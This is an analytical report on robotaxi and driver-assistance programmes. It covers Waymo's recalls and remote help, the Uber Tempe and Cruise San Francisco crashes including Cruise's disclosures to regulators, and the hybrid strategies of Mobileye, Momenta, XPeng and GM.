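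Waymo's cars needed remote help 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides and once every 206 miles. Tesla owners logged a critical intervention every 340 miles in 2025, but this does not show that Tesla's software was better, because a Waymo requests help when its software has low confidence, whereas a Tesla driver often has to catch an error that the software has missed. Still, Waymo's rate per mile did not fall from the previous quarter, and unless it falls, the company will need more remote help as its mileage grows.

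Remote agents also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a report criticising the whole industry for secrecy about remote staff and for wide differences in their qualifications and response times.

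Waymo relies on detailed maps too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes them as a kind of memory, so the car's computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. AI now keeps the maps up to date, but people first drive manually in each new place. Waymo also needs depot staff to maintain the cars and other staff to collect stranded ones.

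A citywide problem can strand many cars at once. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

### Faults that reached the whole fleet

A human driver who misunderstands a rule doesn't pass the mistake on to other drivers. Waymo's cars share their software, so one bad update can introduce the same mistake into thousands of them, which is how the school-bus fault spread.

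American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and wait until it turns off its red lights and folds away its stop arm. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the bus's way, and the car drove on too soon.

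Waymo put the release on most of the fleet in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time. At that rate, it covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the update. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

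The gradual rollout had not exposed the fault in the weeks before mid-September. This is unsurprising, since a small group of cars may meet few school buses in a short trial.

The recall's new software did not fully fix the problem, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars. The agent's wrong answer in January was a different failure, because the car had stopped and requested help. But another Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

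The flooding fault was much older. Its recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduced the danger by shrinking the operating domain, but did not make the cars stop for deep water. Waymo was still working on the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

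Motorway construction zones led to the third recall, of 3,871 vehicles. One Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted motorway driving until staff had put operational measures in place to handle closures better. Despite these measures, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May, because the software had failed to recognise the works or had prioritised avoiding other hazards.

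The committee restricted motorway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that every driverless car received new software between 16 and 29 June. The cars now recognise construction zones better and slow down when they may be in one. The fault caused no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

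Waymo probably lost business because of the restriction. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and rose to about 357,000 in September. Hubbard links the dip to the motorway pause and says Waymo returned to motorways at the end of July, while Waymo reported in its filing that the return began on 25 June. Both may be right if Waymo restored the service in stages.

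A company that owns all its cars can correct them without waiting for customers to act. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the usual process. An AI system called the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo generates examples of what the car should have done, retrains the software on them and tests the result in simulation. The new version must then pass the safety review before it goes out to the fleet. A separate program in each car checks every planned movement against traffic law and the limits of physics. It can block a dangerous plan, but it probably helps less when the car has failed to recognise that a lane is closed.

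### The child struck in Santa Monica

The crash in Santa Monica, California, involved a single car, and the evidence so far does not point to a particular software fault. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving away at 17 miles per hour after dropping off a passenger at an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queued on the other side of the road and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo from behind a stopped SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

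The car was moving at less than 6 miles per hour when it struck her, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). Braking had removed at least seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed, and may well have spared her a serious injury.

It is less clear that the car should have been going 17 miles per hour. The speed limit was 25, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact. NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful human driver might have gone more slowly there. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, and the NTSB's preliminary account in March did not give a probable cause.

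## Uber and Cruise: leapfrog programmes that ended

Waymo is the leapfrog developer that lasted, so judging the route by Waymo alone would make it look safer than it is. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), also set out to build driverless taxis without first selling driver assistance. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, before the company had launched a driverless service. Cruise launched one but lost its California permits two years later, after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street.

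### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber set up its self-driving division in 2015. By March 2018 it was testing modified Volvo SUVs in five places, including Tempe, Arizona, where it had 40 cars and 254 safety drivers. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of the cars was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. The table is based on the car's own data, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

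| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
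| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when the car was still about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its previous positions, but discarded Herzberg's each time it reclassified her. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. For four seconds it tracked her walking towards the car's path without predicting that she would enter it. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to watch for them.

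The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second in any emergency that called for very hard braking, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. If the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

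The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. To miss her, it only needed to slow down enough for her to walk clear. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British group Thatcham Research got similar results on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

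### The safety driver and her employer

The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave her distraction as the probable cause.

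It also held Uber responsible for failing to plan for such distraction. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and the whole fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had little reason to expect trouble. The agency reviewed research in fields from air traffic control to industrial monitoring, which found that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Urmson had feared this effect in customers, and here it appeared in a trained employee who was not allowed to use her phone.

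Those laps also did not show that the car was safe. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 laps without a death would show only that the risk was below about one death per 17,000 laps. Each lap was 11.2 miles, so that upper limit is about 500 times the human death rate per mile.

Uber also had cameras filming its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, so the company knew about the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had received a performance award a few months earlier.

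In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had sat in the passenger seat, logging unusual events on a laptop. Now the driver had to log them on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Cruise was still using two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and Arizona did not require it to apply for permission to test.

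Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency. In December 2020, more than two years after the crash, Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving developer.

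Uber protected its customers by holding back its product, but this didn't protect other road users. A leapfrog developer exposes other road users to an unfinished system from the first day of road testing. Waymo took the same kind of risk in its testing, and the size of that risk depends heavily on how well the developer supervises its tests.

### The Cruise car in San Francisco

Cruise began in 2013, and GM bought it in 2016. Cruise started giving driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and charging for them in June 2022. After the crash that ended the service, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes of the crash.

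On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour, threw her into the Cruise car's lane and drove off. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. She survived with severe injuries.

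Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, since she landed in the robotaxi's lane only 0.78 seconds before the impact and people usually take more than a second to react. Koopman (2024) replied in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the robotaxi had earlier warnings. It had been tracking the woman and the Nissan, and its camera recorded their collision 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, but its software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

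The distances support Koopman. The Cruise car was travelling at about 18 miles per hour, roughly 75 feet from the point of impact, when the Nissan hit the pedestrian, and Exponent's figures imply that it could stop in about 21 feet. Koopman also pointed out that the car had accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk.

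### Why the car pulled over

The Cruise car stopped within two seconds of hitting the pedestrian, but then moved again and dragged her. Its software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision, to get clear of traffic.

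The software located the impact from the last positions it had tracked. By then the woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side collision. The car was already in the outermost lane, which should have satisfied the rule, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, to find an acceptable place to stop.

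The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet, but her body was obstructing a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a separate safety response that stopped the car. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Apart from the map error, the main weakness was a design that let the car move after hitting someone without establishing where that person was.

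Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argued that the car should have needed their permission to move. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. This is plausible even though Uber's safety driver did not prevent the Tempe crash, because that driver had to notice a hazard in the dark within a few seconds, while anyone sitting in the Cruise car would have felt the impact and known to keep the car still.

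### What Cruise told the regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. Senior managers were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They had shown journalists a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, and they did not correct the story once they knew about the dragging.

That day Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise staff planned to play a full 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel thinks they probably played it, but that a bad internet connection may have hidden the crucial part. Nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Later that afternoon Cruise played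 the video to San Francisco officials without technical problems, and they immediately asked why the car had moved again.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the department gave two reasons: the car's behaviour raised doubts about how other Cruise cars would respond to accidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge their safety. The DMV might therefore have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything, though Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

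The law firm found no evidence that Cruise's staff meant to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. Its criticisms of its own client are therefore more convincing than its conclusion about intent.

Within days, Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). The company later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

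### Expansion and the end of the programme

Cruise had been expanding quickly. Within about a year of its first driverless rides in San Francisco, it had permits for Phoenix and was pursuing a service in Austin. It also explored Nashville, Japan and Dubai. San Francisco had asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements before allowing expansion in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). The commission instead approved a broad expansion in August 2023. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, as InsideEVs reported.

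Even so, Cruise was talking to the DMV in October about enlarging its fleet, while the department was still asking about the dragging. A single crash that another driver started is weak evidence that Cruise had launched too early, but trying to grow so soon after the DMV had told it to shrink is stronger evidence that commercial pressure was driving it to expand faster than its safety work justified.

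Waymo moved more slowly than Cruise, taking eleven years to open a driverless service to the public, compared with Cruise's eight. Two years after opening it, Waymo listed driverless miles only in Phoenix and San Francisco. Slow expansion gave Waymo more time to find problems while it had few cars on the road, though it did not prevent the school-bus or flooding faults. After the Santa Monica crash, a remote agent directed the car to the kerb, which was closer to what Koopman recommends.

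For more than a year GM's executives said that Cruise's robotaxis would return, but on 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis and move the engineers to driver assistance. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, according to *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024).

GM said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi development because the market was increasingly competitive and expanding the business would take too much time and money. Mary Barra, its chief executive, told analysts that running and growing a robotaxi service would take "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*.

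These reasons are commercial, and some would have applied without the crash. But the suspension made the investment look worse, because GM was still paying for development while Cruise earned no driverless fares and Waymo kept growing. GM's withdrawal left Tesla as the only American carmaker still developing robotaxis, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024).

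## Companies that do both

Companies on the hybrid route combine supervised and driverless products, betting that work on each can improve the other. Tesla joined them when it began running its own robotaxis. Mobileye, Momenta and XPeng started by selling driver assistance, while GM and Waymo are bringing technology from robotaxis to private cars. GM closed Cruise's robotaxi programme and moved the engineers to driver assistance, betting that their work on a driverless taxi could improve a car with a driver.

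### Mobileye: one system sold in steps

Mobileye is an Israeli supplier controlled by Intel. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*, more than 230 million cars on the road contain a Mobileye chip, mostly for basic features such as automatic emergency braking. Each product in the company's advanced series leaves less for the driver to do than the one before. The table combines Mobileye's product descriptions with the sensor list for Volkswagen's ID. Buzz, an electric van that uses the driverless product.

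| Product | The person's role | Main chips | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surround ADAS | Watches the road; may let go of the wheel on motorways | 1 | 5 or 6 cameras, 1 to 5 radars |
| SuperVision | Watches the road; may let go of the wheel on most kinds of road | 2 | 11 cameras, at least 1 radar |
| Chauffeur | May look away on motorways, but must take over on request | 3 or 4 | 11 cameras, surround radars, front lidar |
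| Drive (in the ID. Buzz) | None | 4 | 13 cameras, 5 radars, 9 lidars |

All four use the same type of chip, the same maps and much of the same software for recognising the surroundings and choosing a manoeuvre, according to AllMind's *MBLY Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The maps are made with data from customers' cars. In 2025, eight million cars sent back data from more than 32 billion miles, or about 88 million miles a day. That is three times what Tesla's customers were driving with FSD in April 2026, but a person does the driving in most of the cars that supply Mobileye's data. Mobileye counts nearly 300,000 cars with SuperVision, which is less than 4% of eight million. Data from cars driven by people show where the lanes are and how people use them, but not what the software would have got wrong.

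Mobileye's biggest addition on the way to driverless operation is a second model of the car's surroundings, built from radar and lidar and kept separate from the one built from cameras. Most developers merge the signals from all their sensors into one model. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes how the company tested the two models in separate fleets, one of which had no cameras. In the driverless car, the radar and lidar model backs up the cameras, a role the driver has in a SuperVision car.

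Using two channels can reduce the data needed for validation. Suppose each channel misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, hours. By the 3/*n* rule, Mobileye would need about 30,000 hours without a miss to support the rate for each channel, compared with 300 million to support the combined rate by testing the car as a whole. Mobileye therefore expected to validate each channel with tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions.

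The estimate holds only if the two channels fail independently. If 1% of the cameras' misses coincide with a miss by the radar and lidar, perhaps in heavy rain, both fail about once in a million hours, which is 100 times as often as if their misses were independent. Mobileye can find out how often misses coincide only by running the two channels together for a very long time. Both channels also use the same driving rules, so neither backs up the other if those rules are wrong.

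Mobileye had not put the complete system into driverless public service by late 2026. In July, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA began carrying the public in Hamburg, with safety drivers. That month, on Mobileye's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said he expected commercial service to start in Orlando by the end of the year and in Los Angeles in 2027. With about two months left in the year, Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026) reported approval for public deployment in Norway but only closed-track testing in Orlando.

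Mobileye also plans to run its own robotaxis in at least one American city in 2027. Popa (2026) pointed out in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* that, after 25 years of selling to carmakers, the company will be competing with some of them. Shashua told analysts that customers had reacted well overall because the plan showed commitment to the technology, though he had an incentive to reassure investors. He also expected to test and update the software faster outside a carmaker's programme. If he is right, the carmakers that pay for Mobileye's development also slow its driverless work.

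### Momenta: two legs and a flywheel

Momenta, a Chinese supplier, develops both driver assistance for mass-market cars and driverless vehicles, a strategy it describes as a flywheel with two legs. As at Tesla, recordings from customers' cars help train the software, which Momenta then improves in both products. Better products should sell more cars, which then supply more recordings.

Momenta's consumer business is much larger than its robotaxi business. More than a million vehicles had its system by July 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Officially Announces Installations Surpass One Million* (2026). Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) reports that the company listed its shares in Hong Kong and obtained a licence to test robotaxis on Shenzhen roads in the same month.

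Momenta also launched a driverless delivery service in Suzhou. The vans use a driving model that the company first developed for passenger cars, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robovan Launches in Suzhou Xiangcheng, Starting Scaled Operations* (2026). This is direct evidence that such a model can transfer to driverless vehicles, although delivery is easier than a taxi service because a van full of parcels can stop and wait for help without stranding anyone.

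Momenta's passenger service in Europe is at an earlier stage. On 18 November 2026 it opened a pilot in northern Munich with the ride-hailing company Uber. Monika (2026), in *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich*, reported that rides were free and that every car carried a trained safety operator. Momenta has a permit to test Level 4 cars on city streets anywhere in Germany. Even with a million customer cars, most of them presumably in China, Momenta could not skip the safety-operator stage that Waymo went through in Phoenix from 2017.

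Momenta also plans a Level 3, or eyes-off, product, which falls between driver assistance and full autonomy. *Momenta将与车企合作量产L3级自动驾驶车型 计划探索订阅收费模式* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网), says the first car to have it will be SAIC Audi's E7X, in 2027 if regulations allow. Momenta is considering charging for the feature by subscription.

### XPeng: from a family car to a taxi

XPeng makes its own cars and driving software, and its technology has moved from consumer cars to robotaxis. Its robotaxi is a version of XPeng's flagship car, the GX, and the first one left the production line in May 2026. It has four of XPeng's own chips and runs XPeng's second-generation "vision-language-action" model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into driving. XPeng hopes that reusing its models will help the taxi cope with a wider range of roads, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏Robotaxi获广州L4示范运营资格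 初期凭邀请码开放体验* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Unlike Mobileye, XPeng has not added a second sensor channel for driverless work. 郑 (2026) reported in *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质* that its taxi relies on cameras, with no lidar or high-definition maps. This makes the taxi cheaper and keeps it closer to the consumer car, but leaves it with no independent system to catch what the cameras miss.

The programme has moved quickly. XPeng says it took eight months to begin road tests with no safety driver at the wheel, and eleven to get permission for a trial service throughout Guangzhou, which it received in October 2026. Waymo took eleven years to open its driverless service. But XPeng had already spent years developing and selling driver assistance before those eleven months began, and it had not yet opened a driverless service when they ended.

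On 25 November XPeng began carrying passengers with the driver's seat empty, according to *小鹏Robotaxi开启主驾无人载客体验，已获批L4级示范运营资质* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. But in August its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, had set 2027 as the target for carrying passengers with no safety staff, and XPeng had built a platform for taking control remotely. Until XPeng says more, it is safer to count these trips as supervised, like the trips in Tesla's first robotaxis in Austin.

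The trial is also small. XPeng had completed just over 2,000 internal test rides by October, and passengers still needed an invitation code. Even if every ride had gone perfectly, the 3/*n* rule would only put the rate of serious failures below about one in 670 rides, which is far too weak to justify removing the last supervisor.

XPeng plans to supply the car and software to partners around the world rather than run large fleets itself. It would earn money from sales, technical services and a share of fares, while its partners would pay for the depots and staff that a taxi service needs.

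### GM and Waymo: from taxis to private cars

GM used to develop both robotaxis and driver assistance, but now works only on automation for consumer cars. Its Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In October 2025 GM said it was adding technology from Cruise, its former robotaxi unit, including AI models trained on five million driverless miles and software that simulates test drives. It plans to offer eyes-off driving from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV.

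The Escalade will have lidar, like Cruise's taxis and unlike current Super Cruise cars, so Cruise's software should suit it better than it suits Super Cruise. But Cruise gathered most of its experience on city streets, while GM's customers use Super Cruise mainly on motorways. Cruise's simulator and training methods may therefore be more useful to GM than the five million miles of driving.

Waymo may also move into personally owned cars. In April 2025 it announced a preliminary agreement with Toyota to explore using Waymo's technology in them. The two companies gave no model, price or date, so the agreement is weak evidence that a taxi system can become a consumer product.

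Remote assistance is one of the difficulties. If private cars needed it as often as Waymo's California taxis did in the third quarter of 2026, a car driven 30 miles a day would need help about once a week, and a million such cars would make about 146,000 requests a day. Waymo's California fleet made about 162,000 in that entire quarter. An owner in the driver's seat could deal with many of these requests, but could not then sleep through the journey or send the car out empty.

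### What each line gives the other

Sharing is easiest to confirm in hardware. The ID. Buzz robotaxi has two control boards of the same type that Porsche will use for SuperVision, so Mobileye can spread the cost of one design over both products. But the robotaxi needs twice as many chips and many more sensors.

Consumer cars and robotaxis supply each other with different kinds of data. Consumer cars cover far more roads, so they are better for making maps and finding rare events. Robotaxis carry better sensors. About 100 ID. Buzz test vehicles record video, radar and lidar together, and Mobileye uses the recordings to check its consumer software. If the cameras put a lorry 60 metres away and the lidar measures 52, engineers have found an error, and correcting it improves SuperVision cars that have no lidar. Consumer cars without lidar, however, cannot supply lidar data to train the second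 channel.

A supplier also has to get the data from carmakers' customers. Eight million cars contribute data to Mobileye, only about 3.5% of those with its chips. Many of the rest are probably too old to take part, but carmakers also have to join the scheme, and three did so in 2025. XPeng and Tesla have an advantage because they make their own cars.

The software for recognising lanes, vehicles and people transfers well between assisted and driverless cars. SuperVision's camera system came out of Mobileye's driverless research. But a driverless car also has to decide where to stop when it is lost and what to do after a collision, while an assisted car can leave these decisions to its driver. Cruise's car made the wrong decision after a collision when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. Millions of supervised cars would have provided little practice at such decisions, because their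 drivers would have taken over.

Evidence of safety transfers least well from supervised to driverless cars, because a supervised car's record includes its driver's corrections. Mobileye has by far the largest consumer base of these companies, but it was still using safety drivers in late 2026.

Cost is another reason the products remain separate. In 2025 Mobileye expected SuperVision to cost carmakers $2,000 to $2,500 per car and Chauffeur less than $6,000, according to WardsAuto. It now estimates that a robotaxi, including the vehicle, costs under $100,000. Mobileye estimates that the taxi would earn $125,000 a year, cost a few tens of thousands a year to run, and pay for itself in little more than a year. A private car earns no fares, so its buyer has much less reason to pay for nine lidars.

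XPeng avoids this gap by using cameras in both products. If cameras are enough, XPeng will have a cheap taxi that benefits from almost everything it learns from its consumer cars. If they are not, it will have to add sensors and develop software for them, and the taxi will have less in common with the consumer cars.

Liability changes at a different point, between hands-off and eyes-off driving. Drivers using SuperVision remain responsible, while those using Chauffeur may look away. The carmaker can hardly blame a Chauffeur driver for missing a hazard, so more of the cost of a crash is likely to fall on the companies that built the system. This helps explain why Mobileye, Momenta and GM all scheduled their eyes-off products for later, although hands-off driving was already on sale.

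Carmakers are cautious about buying such systems. Shashua said that orders for the advanced products would depend partly on how well the first ones performed on the road, and that some carmakers were meanwhile trying combinations of technology from several suppliers in low-volume models. Mobileye expects to ship slightly fewer than 60,000 SuperVision systems in 2026, compared with about 39 million chips in all. So far, basic driver assistance is paying for the driverless work, and the advanced consumer products that have most in common with a robotaxi contribute very little.

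## Which route learned faster

Waymo and Tesla each took about a decade to start carrying passengers with nobody supervising the car. Waymo did so more than five years before Tesla, mainly because it started earlier. Since January 2026, Tesla has added cities and driverless miles faster than Waymo did at the same stage, but Waymo still has far more driverless experience. Tesla's customers gave it hundreds of times more supervised driving to learn from than Waymo had, but there is little sign that this helped it go driverless sooner.

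### Comparing the clocks

| Measure | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme to driverless rides | 11 years (2009 to October 2020) | 10 years 3 months (October 2015 to January 2026) |
| First taxi passengers with a supervisor on board to driverless rides | About 3 years (from 2017) | 7 months (from June 2025) |
| Driverless rides to a million driverless miles | 27 months | About 8 months |
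| Cities with driverless rides six months after the first | 1 | 6 |
| Total driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Up to 10 million by December 2026 |

The starting dates are not quite comparable, because Waymo's is the beginning of a research project and Tesla's is the day Autopilot reached customers. The table leaves out Tesla's development before that day. In *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, an analysis from the research firm Sacra, Asplund dates Autopilot to 2014, which would bring Tesla's total to more than eleven years. Tesla's seven months from first taxi passengers to driverless rides also make its progress look faster than it was, because its customers had been supervising the software on city streets since 2020.

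Cruise took the same leapfrog route as Waymo and needed eight years. The gap between Cruise and Waymo was therefore larger than the gap between Waymo and Tesla, so calendar time is weak evidence of which route is quicker.

Mileage comparisons can mislead too. Kothari compared Tesla's 10 million autonomous miles, which took less than 18 months, with Waymo's first 10 million, which took ten years. But nearly all of Waymo's early miles had a safety driver, while most of Tesla's 10 million were probably driverless. Measured from the start of each service, Tesla reached a million driverless miles about three times as fast as Waymo.

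In December, Tesla's robotaxis were covering about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times as many as six weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). That is about 1.6 million miles a week, compared with the 3.9 million that Waymo averaged from April to June. If nearly all of Tesla's miles were driverless and Waymo had not grown since, Waymo's lead in weekly mileage would have shrunk from seven times in October to about two and a half.

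Tesla took about as many years as Waymo to reach driverless service, but its customers first drove at least 350 times as many supervised miles. Waymo had about 20 million supervised miles when it opened its driverless service. Tesla's customers passed 10 billion in the spring of 2026, and the daily rates that Electrek reported imply that they had driven more than 7 billion by January.

Tesla spent little to collect those miles because its customers were driving anyway. Each Waymo mile also provided more information, since Waymo used trained drivers, lidar and detailed maps, and its software only had to handle part of Phoenix. Even so, if mileage had been the main obstacle, Tesla should have finished long before it did.

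### What a supervised mile teaches

The main benefit of a large fleet is meeting rare events often. Asplund estimates that Tesla's customers drive about 1 billion miles a month and Waymo's fleet about 20 million. If a car meets a particular hazard, such as a ladder falling off a lorry, once every 10 million miles, Tesla's fleet would meet it about 100 times a month and Waymo's about twice. Waymo's fleet would not meet it at all in roughly one month in seven, and would need more than four years to collect 100 examples.

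A hazard that appears once per billion miles would still turn up about once a month in Tesla's fleet. Engineers can hardly train software on an event they have never recorded, so this is an advantage, provided the car flags the event for saving.

Takeovers are harder to learn from. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers who used either carmakers' own driver assistance or openpilot, an open-source system. Only 6,206 happened while the driver carried on in the lane or behind another car. In most of the others, the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which the system could not handle. Tesla's software attempts those manoeuvres itself, so a smaller share of its takeovers may be uninformative.

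Drivers also tend to act late. The researchers looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the cars came closer to colliding in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Software that copied the whole recording would learn to brake late too.

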